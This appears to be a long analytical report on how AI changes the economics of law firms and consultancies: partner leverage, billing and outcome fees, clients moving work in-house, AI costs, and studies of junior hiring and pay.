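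Extra work is much more profitable under fixed fees. In one of KM/JD Consulting's cases, lawyers finish fixed-fee work 10 percent faster and use the time saved to do more of it. Payroll doesn't change, and profit from that work rises by 28 percent. But KM/JD assumes that partners speed up as much as associates do.

AI may let each manager supervise more juniors, but only up to a limit. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) presents a theoretical model that splits the time a manager spends on each worker into a routine part, which AI can shrink, and decisions that still need a person. Suppose each junior takes up 20 percent of a manager's time, including 8 percentage points for such decisions. The manager can supervise five juniors today. In the model, even if AI removed all the routine work, the limit would be 12.5.

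AI could reduce the number of people each expert supervises. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models a firm where AI helps workers with problems beyond their own knowledge. As the AI improves, the firm may employ less knowledgeable workers, who need more oversight. If AI also makes people much faster at work they already understand, the firm prefers more knowledgeable workers, and each expert can supervise more of them.

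A shortage of partner time also makes checking more expensive. The break-even share of 65 percent is based on valuing a partner's hour at $600, but each of her hours also brings in work for associates. If 150 hours of checking led her to handle a tenth fewer matters, the firm would have to keep 81 percent of the old fees for the replaced work to break even.

### Steeper pyramids and higher markups

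The effect of AI on any firm like this depends on how many associate hours it replaces for each partner. At KM/JD's firm, the number is 2,000. If nothing else changes,

loss per partner under hourly billing = hours replaced × (billing rate − cost per hour)

gain per partner under fixed fees = hours replaced × cost per hour

Partners in a steeper pyramid could lose or gain more. With five associates per partner instead of two and a half, the potential loss and gain would each double from $300,000 to $600,000. A higher markup increases the loss and the break-even share but not the gain, because the firm can't save more than its associates cost.

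The hypothetical firm in Mondaq's *What If DOGE Paid a Visit to Your Law Firm* has almost the same leverage as KM/JD's but a higher markup. Its 50 partners bill $900 an hour and its 120 associates bill $500, each for 1,500 hours a year. The firm's annual costs are $80 million, including $30 million in associate pay. If the firm saves only that pay when the associates leave, their markup multiple is 3. Each partner makes $1.55 million a year.

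If AI replaced 40 percent of the associates' hours, each partner would make $1.07 million under hourly billing, a 31 percent drop in income, or $1.79 million under fixed fees, a 15 percent gain. Partners at KM/JD's firm would also lose 31 percent under hourly billing, but they would gain 31 percent under fixed fees.

### Licences and computing

The calculations so far leave out the cost of the AI, which was nearly free in 2025. *Here Is How Big Law Is Preparing to Pay* (Strom, 2025) reports an estimate of $50 to $350 a month per lawyer. At the top of that range, the model firm would spend about $1 million a year on its remaining 250 lawyers, or $10,500 per partner. The article also reports that the head of McDermott Will & Emery talked about firms spending $30 million a year, which would have been 1.3 percent of McDermott's revenue. If the model firm spent the same share of its original revenue,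 the cost would be about $31,000 per partner.

These prices may not last. Most legal teams pay a flat fee per user, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Subsidizing Lawyers* estimates that for heavy contract work the fee covers a tenth or less of the computing cost. Lawyers are also using much more AI. Tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) processed on Harvey's legal platform rose fourteenfold in six months, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Increases Token Use 14X in Just 6 Months* (2026). Harvey's main rival, Legora, has announced prices that depend partly on use.

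If the model firm's AI bill rose tenfold, to $10.5 million, each partner would make $105,000 less than in the table's AI cases that keep 150 associates. The break-even share would rise from 50 to about 68 percent. AI would still be much cheaper than an associate, costing about $53 for each hour it replaced, compared with $150 for an associate's hour.

Firms may pass some of this cost on to clients. Harvey's president, Gabe Pereyra, thinks separate charges for tokens could become more common, as they are for other legal technology. None of the firms interviewed for *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Law Firms' Business Models*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, planned to charge clients directly, and one interviewee expected higher rates to cover the cost.

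LawFuel's *Kirkland's $500 Million AI Bet Isn't About Speed* (2026) reports that Kirkland & Ellis is putting $500 million of its own money into an AI platform, far more than a licence costs. The firm has at most about 950 equity partners, so that is more than $500,000 for each of them, though they made over $11 million each in 2025. Its chair, Jon Ballis, says the firm will "lean into" value-based pricing, which means charging by what the work is worth to the client. This makes sense, because if AI reduces the hours a job takes, billing those hours at the old rates would bring in less revenue.

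### Salaries fall later than hours

When AI first cuts the hours, all 250 associates are still on the payroll. If they stayed for a full year, partners would make only $360,000 each under hourly billing. Under fixed fees they would make $960,000, no more than before, because the firm wouldn't have saved anything yet.

The firm could dismiss 100 associates or wait for them to leave. If a quarter left each year, as at many consultancies, and the firm replaced nobody, it would get down to 150 associates in a little under two years. In the first year it would have about 218 on average, and each partner would make about $456,000 under hourly billing. The real figure would probably be lower, since the firm would still have to pay for some office space after the associates who used it had left.

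A gradual change is much easier to absorb. If hours fell by 12 percent a year, they would be down 40 percent after four years. People would ordinarily leave faster than that, so the firm could even keep hiring.

Midsize US law firms have recently struggled with payrolls that were too large for demand, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Thomson Reuters reports that they hired aggressively in 2021 and 2022, just before demand softened and inflation rose. Their profit per lawyer didn't return to its 2021 peak until 2025.

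A smaller payroll gives a firm some protection against this. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) compares a permanent team, which a firm pays even when there is no work, with AI that it buys as orders arrive. A firm does better with the permanent team in a busy market and with the smaller payroll in a quiet one. At KM/JD's firm, a slow year in which each associate billed 200 fewer hours would cost each partner $150,000 with 250 associates, but $90,000 with 150.

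### More profitable, or finished?

Above the Law's *Time's Up* (2025) calls generative AI an existential threat to the law-firm pyramid. It expects clients to ask why they should pay $500 an hour or more for an associate to do what a machine can do in minutes. *IBM's consulting chief warns AI will 'implode' unprepared rivals* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports a similar warning to consultancies, though it comes from IBM, which competes with them.

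Consulting Quest's *Beyond the Pyramid* argues that AI makes the pyramid more profitable. In its example, a project that used to take ten weeks now takes six, which cuts the consultancy's costs by 30 to 40 percent, but the client still pays for ten weeks. It adds that a partner can now handle twice as many projects.

The two sides agree that AI can do a lot of junior work. They disagree mainly about the price. The table below shows what profit per partner at KM/JD's firm would be under each price assumption, if the firm found enough matters to fill its partners' time and its fixed costs didn't rise.

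| Partner time per matter | Clients pay the old rates for fewer hours | Clients pay the old fee |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $660,000 | $1,260,000 |
| Down by a quarter | $810,000 | $1,910,000 |
| Down by half | $1,110,000 | $3,210,000 |

Consulting Quest's assumptions lead to the $3.21 million, more than three times what partners made before. That result is hard to believe for a whole industry, because every firm would have to double its number of matters without cutting its fees. Brown and colleagues expect firms in this position to compete for one another's clients by charging less per matter. Consulting Quest itself doubts that prices can hold once clients compare how long projects take now with how long they took three years ago.

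But cheaper drafting would not destroy the pyramid just because a firm bills by the hour. Even in the worst case in the table, each remaining associate brings in twice what she costs, and associates supply $450,000 of each partner's $660,000. To wipe out that contribution, clients would have to push the associates' rate down from $300 to $150 an hour, or AI would have to take over the rest of their work without the firm charging for it.

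## Who keeps the savings, the firm or its clients?

Who keeps the savings from AI depends on how the firm charges and what other options the client has for getting the work done. So far, the most expensive law firms have raised their prices, while large clients are pressing technology consultancies to cut theirs.

### Three ways to charge for one project

At McKinsey's government rates, the warehouse project costs the supermarket chain $827,000, including $407,000 for 1,200 hours of analysts' time. Suppose AI lets the analysts do their part in 600 hours, including time spent checking its drafts. An analyst costs the firm about $117 per billed hour, counting benefits and payroll taxes, so the firm saves about $70,000 once it cuts its payroll to match.

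If the firm bills by the hour, the client's bill falls by $204,000, nearly three times the $70,000 the firm saves. If the firm charges a fixed fee of $827,000, it keeps all of the savings.

An outcome fee depends on the result the client gets. Suppose the chain pays $527,000 whatever happens, and another $600,000 if its distribution costs fall by an agreed amount within a year. With an even chance of success, the fee still averages $827,000, and the firm keeps the $70,000. But on any one project, the firm will collect either $300,000 above the average or $300,000 below it.

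| Fee | Client's bill | Firm's profit | How the firm can earn more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | Down $204,000 | Down $134,000 | Bill more hours |
| Fixed | Unchanged | Up $70,000 | Use fewer hours |
| Outcome | Unchanged on average | Up $70,000 on average | Make the agreed result more likely |

Each kind of fee can encourage the firm to act against the client's interests. A firm that bills by the hour has little reason to buy software that saves time. Under a fixed fee, it may skip checks the client would have wanted. An outcome fee gives it a reason to put the 600 saved hours back into the project if they would raise the chance of success by more than about 12 percentage points. But the firm would also be inclined to recommend closing a warehouse, since advice to keep both open would never earn the bonus, even if it was right.

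A fixed fee protects the firm's gain only until the next negotiation. Source Global Research, which studies the consulting market, wrote around 2018 that automation was letting consultancies put fewer people on a project, which tempted them to hold their prices and take a higher margin. It added that clients could see this too. On the chain's next project, the firm could cut its price by $70,000, about 8 percent, and do no worse than it did before AI. A finance director who noticed the analysts leaving early will probably ask for a larger cut.

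### Where outcome fees work

Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, use a standard economic model of contracts to work out which fee suits which project. The client can't see how hard or how well the consultants work. It can see their inputs, such as hours, and it can see what happens afterwards, but both are imperfect evidence of effort. The best contract relies more on whichever is the better evidence:

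weight on outcome ÷ weight on inputs = noise in inputs ÷ noise in outcome

Suppose the noise, measured as statistical variance, is 1 for inputs and 9 for results. Results should then count for a ninth as much as inputs. If the firm starts using AI without the client seeing it, the client can no longer tell much from the hours, because a slide may have taken a day or a minute. If that raises the noise in inputs to 3, results should count for a third as much as inputs.

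AI can also make outcomes easier to measure. An agent that runs in the chain's own delivery system records every late lorry and every cost, but those records still can't show whether costs fell because of the consultants' advice or because fuel got cheaper. If this attribution problem accounts for 4 of the 9 units of noise, even perfect measurement would only raise the ratio to three quarters. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos therefore expect many projects to settle on a mixture of fixed and outcome fees rather than move on to pure outcome fees.

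The model has a second result, which sellers of outcome pricing mention less often. When inputs and outcomes are both poor evidence, tying the fee to either puts risk on the consultants without improving their incentives much, so a plain retainer is better. Much strategy advice fits this case, since its effects may take years to appear.

Accenture has funded the Stanford laboratory where Brynjolfsson works, and conversations with three Accenture executives helped inspire the framework, but the firm had no say over the paper. A more serious limitation is that the model has only been compared with a few firms' published practices. That comparison makes the model plausible but doesn't test it.

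### How far firms have moved

Many consultancies still rely on time-and-materials contracts, under which clients pay for the hours or days worked. James O'Dowd of the recruitment firm Patrick Morgan says in City AM's *Cuts, struggles and breakups* that the big consultancies are built to grow through such contracts.

McKinsey seems to have gone furthest towards outcome fees. Michael Birshan, who runs its British business, told reporters in November 2025 that outcomes determined about a quarter of the firm's global fees, according to the Miami Herald. City AM's *AI is driving McKinsey’s business model and talent overhaul* puts performance-based fees at roughly a third of the total, citing one unnamed person. The two figures may not measure the same thing, so they don't establish that the share rose. Most outcome contracts also keep a fixed minimum, so the money at risk could be much less than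 either figure.

City AM also reports that McKinsey plans to pay partners more in shares of the firm and perhaps less in cash. That change would suit a firm that now collects its fees later and less predictably than it used to.

BCG's chief executive, Christoph Schweizer, told The Wall Street Journal in May 2026 that three quarters of the firm's largest AI projects had variable fees, which depend on outcomes. For the rest of its work, he put the share at "significantly less than a third". The practice is not new, as he said his first project as a partner also had a variable fee.

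There is less evidence on the Big Four. F1GMAT, a site for business-school applicants, reports that EY issued a guide to outcome pricing in February 2026, but that doesn't show how many clients pay this way. Law firms have changed their pricing least and still bill most of their work by the hour.

### Clients ask for their share

In August 2026, The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* reported that companies were demanding savings from Accenture and the Big Four. Stenlund (2026), in *Konsulter blir överflödiga när bolag tar hem arbetet*, a Swedish summary of the Financial Times' reporting, writes that the companies want lower prices, different kinds of fees and smaller teams.

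Some clients have already cut back on consultants. UniCredit, an Italian bank, spent 24 percent less on them in the first half of 2026, and Société Générale in France spent 9 percent less. Commerzbank in Germany plans to invest €600 million in AI by 2030 and expects to save €500 million a year, partly on consultants. Bayer, the drug company, is using 30 AI agents to help modernise one of its main business systems, and aims to finish with far fewer consultants than such a project would normally need.

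Banks cut their consulting budgets for many reasons, and these figures don't separate the effect of AI from ordinary cost-cutting. Clients were also unhappy with the work. In a Source Global survey, only about a third thought that IT projects led by outside advisers had been a complete success.

The market hasn't shrunk either. Stenlund cites a Source Global forecast that companies will spend about $420 billion on technology consultants in 2026, 8 percent more than in 2025. Strategy consulting grew by 2.3 percent in 2025 and may grow by 4 percent in 2026, according to *Consulting firms were never really selling slides* (Neely, 2026), which summarises an essay by Rod Moshtagi and Sayash Kapoor. But prices could be falling even as spending grows. If the average project became 10 percent cheaper and clients bought 20 percent more projects, spending would rise by 8 percent.

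Conditions also vary by country and firm. KPMG partly blamed weaker client spending when it cut jobs in its British advisory business, according to Business Matters' *KPMG to cut 200 UK advisory roles as too few consultants quit* (2026).

### When is it worth doing the work in-house?

A client can bargain harder if it could do the work itself. Zhang and colleagues give a simple condition for when that makes sense. In-house work has a fixed yearly cost *F*, for people and systems, and a further cost for each job. The client should take a category of work in-house if the number of jobs each year is more than

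*F* ÷ (outside price − inside cost per job)

Suppose the supermarket chain pays a law firm $5,000 to review each new lease. Its own lawyers could review one for $2,000, plus a fixed cost of $240,000 a year. Using them would save $3,000 per lease, so the chain would need 240,000 ÷ 3,000 = 80 leases a year to cover the fixed cost. It has only 60, so it uses the law firm.

AI then cuts the fixed cost to $200,000 and the cost per lease to $1,000. The threshold falls to 50 leases, and the chain could now review its own leases for $4,333 each, including a share of the fixed cost. To keep the work, the law firm must charge less than that. If AI has also cut the firm's cost by $1,000 per lease, the firm can pass slightly more than $667 of that saving on to the chain and keep the rest.

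The firm may have to give up more of the savings if other firms are bidding. At an outside price of $3,000, the threshold would be 100 leases, higher than before AI. Cheaper drafting can therefore lead clients to send more legal work to outside firms, if those firms' costs fall faster than the clients' own.

The condition also suggests that consultancies should worry about clients that often need the same kind of work. A large bank changes its computer systems all year round, so it can spread a fixed cost over many projects. The supermarket chain closes a warehouse perhaps once in ten years, so a permanent team would have little to do.

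### What American lawyers and litigants did

Zhang and colleagues used census surveys from 42 states to see whether companies were taking legal work in-house. In 2010, 22.8 percent of lawyers employed in the private sector worked outside law firms, mostly for companies that might otherwise have hired a law firm. That share rose to 28.7 percent in 2019 and 29.0 percent in 2024, so nearly all of the increase came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

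They also compared 19 industries and found no sign that those using more AI had hired more in-house lawyers. This is fairly weak evidence, because a company may use AI in its factories and not in its legal department. If AI lets an in-house lawyer review twice as many leases, the company could also stop sending them to a law firm without hiring anyone, and this change would not appear in the headcount data. The data also stop in 2024, before models could do much of this work.

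Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies have held back because AI still fails to fully complete most complex legal tasks. All three work for micro1, which produces three of the legal-AI benchmarks they cite. They note that independent benchmarks lead to the same conclusion, and their findings on courts, jobs and revenue don't use the benchmarks.

Individuals have changed their behaviour much more. From 2005 to 2022, between 9.5 and 12.1 percent of non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts involved someone without a lawyer. In the 2025 fiscal year, the share was 16.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with petitions from prisoners in the same 89 court districts, about nine in ten of whom already had no lawyer. A change across a whole district, such as a new filing fee, should affect both groups. Relative to prisoners, self-representation among everyone else rose by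 6.6 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier upward trend.

The details suggest that AI is the cause. In civil rights cases, where a plaintiff has to write a long complaint, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from an average of 26 percent to 38 percent. In California's small-claims courts, which use a one-page form, the number of claims didn't rise. Still, the timing alone can't rule out other gradual changes as the cause.

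Lawyers may not have lost much business from this. The number of cases in which everyone had a lawyer also rose, by 21 percent, and households' real spending on legal services in 2025 was 12 percent above its pre-pandemic trend. Many of the people who now represent themselves might not have sued otherwise. Few of them would have hired a large law firm, so the clearest evidence of people replacing lawyers with AI comes mostly from outside the pyramid firms' market.

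### Higher prices for less work

In the earlier example based on Zhang and colleagues' model, a premium firm lost easily moved work to cheaper rivals, and its best price rose from $267 to $320 above cost because the remaining clients cared less about price. We can use the same model to calculate how the firm's profit changes. In the model, each extra dollar on the price loses a constant percentage of the work, and a larger percentage of the easily moved kind. If the prices are hourly and the firm starts with 100,000 hours a year, the results are as follows.

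| | Hours sold | Price above cost | Profit before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rivals improve | 100,000 | $267 | $26.7 million |
| After, with the old price | 69,000 | $267 | $18.4 million |
| After, with the best new price | 58,000 | $320 | $18.7 million |

The price rise recovers only about $0.3 million of the $8.3 million the firm would otherwise lose. So higher rates at a firm like this can be a sign that it is doing worse. The result also depends on the firm's own use of AI staying the same. If it adopts AI too, its costs fall, which gives it a reason to charge less.

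The market for large US law firms looked somewhat like this in 2025, when the Am Law 100's revenue rose by 13 percent on nearly flat hours. The rates these firms agreed with clients rose by about 9 percent, compared with 7.3 percent in Thomson Reuters' wider sample. Revenue rose by more than the rates and hours would suggest because the revenue figure covers more firms than the hours figure does, and includes foreign offices and fees that aren't hourly. Midsize firms' hours grew by roughly 5 percent in the second half of the year.

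The top firms' standard rates were above $1,000 an hour, against about $600 elsewhere, so clients could save up to 40 percent by moving work to a cheaper firm, provided it needed no more hours. That is far more than the discount most firms will offer for using AI.

Cheaper firms also seem more eager to use AI. Zhang and colleagues compared the finances of 41 law firms with rankings, based on a survey of associates, of how well each firm had built AI into its work. Firms in the top group averaged $1.30 million in revenue per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million in the bottom group. The correlation is modest, but firms that compete on price have more to gain from lower costs.

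However, it is hard to attribute much of this to AI. Companies were moving work to cheaper law firms long before 2022. The Am Law 100's inflation-adjusted revenue was 11 percent above its old trend in 2025, but it had been 10 percent above that trend in 2021, during a boom in company takeovers. Hours in tax and patent work, where AI does comparatively well on one benchmark, were 4 to 15 percent below their 2019 level by 2025, but most of that fall had happened by 2022.

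Thomson Reuters' newest data, for the third quarter of 2026, don't show a sharp change either. Demand was still strong in litigation and employment law, tax work had recovered from a weak period, and intellectual property was about flat. The recovery in tax in particular would be surprising if AI were letting clients do without outside lawyers on a large scale.

The firms at the top of the market have so far passed little of their savings on to clients. Their rates have risen, and their partners' profits have risen with them. Clients who want lower bills mostly get them by switching firms.

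### Is consulting going the same way?

Investors don't expect the technology consultancies to do as well as the top law firms. Between January and the end of August 2026, Accenture's shares fell 27 percent and Capgemini's 31 percent, according to Stenlund. Much of Accenture's fall came in June, when it cut its forecast for the year after clients had postponed large projects. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the shares fell 18 percent in one day, and that the company had also factored the war in the Middle East into its forecast.

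*Consulting Firms Face AI Threat as Shares Slide Up to 57%* (Holloway, 2026) reports larger share price falls over the twelve months to June, of more than 57 percent for Accenture and nearly 40 percent for Capgemini. Gateley, a law firm listed in London, lost more than 60 percent, so legal qualifications alone don't protect a firm's share price. Yet the biggest companies' revenues were still growing.

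A company's share price can fall while its revenue grows, because the price reflects profits expected many years ahead. An investor who wants a return of 9 percent a year and expects profits to grow by 5 percent a year forever should pay 25 times next year's profit. If she lowers her growth forecast to 3.5 percent, she should pay about 18 times, or 27 percent less. Accenture's shares could therefore have fallen in 2026 without investors expecting its business to collapse.

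Revenue is growing, but slowly. IBM's consulting arm grew by 1.8 percent in 2025 and by 4 percent in the first quarter of 2026, as Ward-Brennan reports. BCG, which has no traded shares, grew by nearly 7 percent in 2025, down from 10 percent the year before, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Consulting Group Says AI Work Brought 25% of 2025 Revenue* (2026). Schweizer told Bloomberg that AI had added to BCG's value rather than diluted it. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a quarter of BCG's revenue did come from AI work that clients would not have bought from it five years ago.

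Resultsense (2025) reports that some former Big Four partners are founding small competing firms that use AI in place of most juniors. On the warehouse project, such a firm could charge McKinsey's rates for a partner and a manager, add $100,000 for computing and extra checking, and still charge 37 percent less than the old price. But it would lack the famous name that the chain's directors may want on the report. There are no good figures yet on how much business these firms have won.

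The other competitors are the AI companies. OpenAI has set up a business to install its models in large organisations, with McKinsey, Bain and Capgemini as partners, and Anthropic has a similar venture with Blackstone and others, according to F1GMAT. Schweizer says that BCG doesn't compete with them, because they install AI while BCG redesigns the work around it. But Moshtagi and Kapoor, in Neely's summary, think the big consultancies will stay relevant only if they learn to install AI faster than the AI companies learn to manage change in an organisation. Consultancies have the advantage of being able to recommend any company's model.

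Clients can also produce more of the advice themselves. The Logic's *Top consulting firms are being hit by an AI reckoning* describes them as increasingly self-sufficient. They have more freedom to do this than they do with legal work, because anyone may give business advice without a licence.

Moshtagi and Kapoor divide what consultants sell into analysis, judgement, coordination, credibility and accountability, and think AI is already very good at analysis. Analysis is also worth less to a client once every rival can get the same results from the same model. In the warehouse example, the finance director could have his own staff and an AI agent cost the options before he calls a consultant. He might still want an outsider to challenge the numbers, settle the argument between the two depot managers and face the board. At McKinsey's rates, the firm would charge $420,000 for the partner and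 manager who did this, but would lose the $407,000 it used to charge for the analysts.

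## Are firms hiring fewer juniors because of AI?

Many consultancies and accounting firms hire fewer juniors than they did in 2023. AI is probably one reason, though it doesn't yet look like the main one. The Big Four's British firms made their cuts before AI could do much of a junior's work, and most have kept their intakes flat since. The strategy firms say they are hiring more.

### Intakes in 2026

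PwC's British firm hired about 1,300 entry-level recruits in 2026, about as many as in 2025, when it cut the number from 1,500 (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*). Its chief executive, Marco Amitrano, blames economic instability and low investment, and rejects the idea that AI will lead the firm to hire fewer young people. He gave much the same reason for the 2025 cut, though he also wrote then that AI was "reshaping roles" (Fortune, 2025).

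The Big Four together took on 5,400 graduates and apprentices in Britain in 2025, down 17 percent from 6,500 in 2023, according to Oman Observer's *Major accountancy firm plans 30% graduate hiring* (2026). The table also includes an estimate for KPMG from Oman Observer's *Accountancy firms cull 1,100 graduate positions* (2025) and Norwegian figures from Colliander's *Konsultbranschen tvärbromsar* (2026). The 2026 figures for EY, Deloitte and Grant Thornton are the firms' plans.

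| Firm | 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EY, UK | About 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Deloitte, UK | About 1,500 | 1,500 |
| PwC, UK | About 1,300 | 1,300 |
| KPMG, UK | No figure given | About 1,000 |
| Grant Thornton, UK | 340 | About 260 |
| PwC, Norway | 130 | 190 |

KPMG had made the deepest cut, from 1,399 graduates in 2023 to 942. These figures give a drop of 33 percent, though City AM's *Big Four slash graduate jobs as AI takes on entry level work* puts the largest cut at 29 percent. In late 2025, two Big Four executives told the Financial Times that graduate recruitment at Britain's largest consulting and accounting firms would drop by about half in the coming year. That didn't happen at the Big Four, whose combined intake would be only about 19 percent lower even if KPMG hired nobody in 2026.

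Some smaller rivals are growing quickly with private-equity money. Grant Thornton plans to hire 30 percent more juniors, and Cooper Parry, another accounting firm, hired 40 percent more in 2025. These firms can buy much the same AI tools as the Big Four, so the tools alone can't explain which firms are cutting junior hiring.

PwC cut its Norwegian intake by nearly a third in a year when its British intake was flat. Deloitte hired 97 graduates in Norway, down from 172 two years earlier. Weak local demand may explain some of this, since only 28 percent of Norwegian consultancies in a Manpower survey planned to add staff, whereas almost half had planned to a year earlier. In the United States, PwC's chief executive, Paul Griggs, said in August that the firm was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes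 the job*).

Getting a job can become much harder even where firms don't cut junior hiring. The Irish Times' *PwC UK applications jump 35% in graduate jobs drought* (2026) reports 60,000 applications for 2,000 places, though the 2,000 figure probably covers more schemes than the 1,300. If applications rise by 35 percent and the number of places stays the same, each applicant's chance of getting one falls by about a quarter.

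### What McKinsey did after its promise

In September 2025, Eric Kutcher, who chairs McKinsey in North America, said the firm would hire 12 percent more graduates in 2026 than in 2025, though according to People Matters' *McKinsey rejects AI job fears, to boost hiring by 12% in 2026*, the 12 percent referred to its whole North American workforce. By July 2026, McKinsey had raised its hiring targets for interns and full-time recruits, and Blair Ciesil, who helps run its recruiting, expected them to rise again the next year. She gave no numbers in Lem's *The MBB Aren't Hiring Fewer MBAs* (2026), so outsiders cannot check whether the firm reached 12 percent.

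Bain expected its second-largest class of summer associates ever, and BCG said its hiring was in line with past growth. Recruiters have a reason to sound optimistic, but two business schools partly support their claims. London Business School told Lem that hiring by the three firms was on par with earlier years. At Cambridge, the number of students joining the three firms rose, although the share of the class going into consulting overall had fallen from a third to a fifth in a few years. These are mostly MBA students. The three firms' hiring of new graduates without an MBA, who do more of the drafting, could differ.

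McKinsey is also growing from a smaller base. Its headcount fell by more than 10 percent in 18 months, from about 45,000 at the end of 2023 to about 40,000 (Merritt, 2025, *McKinsey’s headcount is down more than 10% in the past 18 months*). Bloomberg's *McKinsey Bosses Plot Thousands of Job Cuts With Fees Under Fire* (2025) reported that the firm's leaders had discussed cutting about 10 percent of staff in departments that don't serve clients. So the firm has been recruiting graduates while trying to shrink its back office.

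### Junior pay and leverage

McKinsey, BCG and Bain haven't raised starting pay for three years. StrategyU puts base pay for new MBAs at $190,000 to $192,000, hardly different from 2023. With 3 percent annual inflation, pay would lose about 8 percent of its value over that time. Namaan Mian of Management Consulted told the Financial Times that firms can now get more out of fewer juniors, which pushes salaries down. But The Irish Times reports that starting pay for Big Four consultants hasn't risen since 2022, so that freeze began too early for AI to be its original cause. Firms can also hold pay down when they have far more good applicants than places.

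AI may have lowered junior pay more widely. *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025) compared US firms by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of the tasks in their occupations a language model could do or speed up. After ChatGPT's release, starting pay for junior positions fell by 6.3 percent at exposed firms relative to the least exposed fifth, while senior starting pay held steady or rose. However, many of the salaries were estimates from a statistical model. Exposed firms also began to hire juniors with less education, which could account for part of the fall.

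US law firms' leverage ratios were still rising in 2025. Replacing many associates with AI would be expected to lower them, but leverage also counts the growing number of non-equity partners as staff, so it can rise even while a firm hires fewer new lawyers.

Grant Thornton might end up with fewer juniors per senior person, even if it hires 30 percent more juniors. It plans to add 160 managing directors to a partnership of 280 within two years, which would increase its senior ranks by 57 percent.

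### Three studies that find an effect

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025, updated May 2026) uses the online résumés of 65 million US workers. It counts a firm as an AI adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,000 firms had done so. Until the end of 2022, the number of juniors followed the same path at these firms as at the other firms. It then fell behind, and after six quarters the gap was about 9 percent. The number of senior staff showed no such break.

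Firms that adopted AI reduced their junior staff mostly by hiring fewer people, since their existing juniors became less likely to leave. They also began to drop tasks that AI can do from their adverts for junior jobs, which is more direct evidence that AI played a part.

The study compares juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, so a slump could explain the result only if it hit juniors harder. Firms that have hired too many people often shrink their next graduate intake before they dismiss anyone, which would look the same as AI replacing juniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger account for industry-wide shocks to juniors and find no sign that interest rates explain the gap, but the firms that adopted AI are much larger than the others and may have had problems that other firms did not.

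The 9 percent figure also compares adopters with other firms and is not a count of lost jobs. Adopters employ about 16 percent of the workers in the data. If they employ the same share of juniors, and other firms changed nothing, a 9 percent loss at adopters would remove only about 1.4 percent of all junior jobs. The relative decline was largest for juniors from middling universities and smaller for those from the most prestigious ones. That may be one reason the strategy firms, which recruit heavily from top universities, can still report growth.

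*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no such gap. Base pay adjusted little. Azar and colleagues found that pay did adjust, but they looked only at new positions.

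These records show that young people did worse in AI-exposed occupations, but they don't show why. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. They also repeated their comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations after adjusting for other differences between occupations.

| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points |
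| Working from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| Both of these and interest rates | 8.0 points |

The last figure is too uncertain to rule out either no gap or a gap of 19 points. Allowing for education makes the biggest difference, perhaps because all graduate jobs have done badly for reasons unrelated to AI. But graduates may instead do the work AI is best at, in which case allowing for education hides part of AI's effect. This uncertainty matters a great deal for consultancies and law firms, which hire almost only graduates for client work.

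A US Census Bureau paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), uses government records instead of résumés or one payroll company's data. It groups workers by industry and state. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, which would leave about 9 points. The method can't distinguish between occupations, so it gives a law firm's receptionist the same exposure as its trainee lawyers.

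### Remote work and earlier declines

Management consultants rank near the top of a widely used index of exposure to AI (Lambert and Schindler, *The Broken Ladder*, 2026). They also rank near the top of an index for working from home, which makes juniors harder to supervise and slows their learning. In the span formula, *h* is the time each referral takes a senior. If working from home raised *h* from 0.5 to 0.6, a senior who could cover ten juniors could cover only about eight.

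Lambert and Schindler tried to separate the effect of AI from that of remote work, using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they analysed each factor alone, high exposure to it predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms that had actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

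Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same measure of remote work, but it explained only about 15 percent of the gap they found. Lambert and Schindler measure juniors' share of new hires, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure how many young workers firms employ. If a consultancy halved its hiring at every level, juniors' share of new hires would stay the same but the firm would soon have fewer young staff, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues would find a large effect where Lambert and Schindler would find none. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data also run about a year later, into a period when AI was much better.

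Remote work is a poor explanation for when the Big Four cut junior hiring. They expanded rapidly during the pandemic, when remote work was at its height, and cut their intakes afterwards. Remote work may still have made juniors less attractive once the boom ended.

The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) reports that adverts for occupations exposed to AI were already declining relative to others before ChatGPT came out, and that the gap stopped widening after 2023. Within exposed occupations, adverts for junior and senior jobs moved roughly in parallel, which counts against the claim that AI replaces juniors in particular. But adverts are a weak measure of hiring at pyramid firms, because a firm can fill a hundred graduate places from a single advert.

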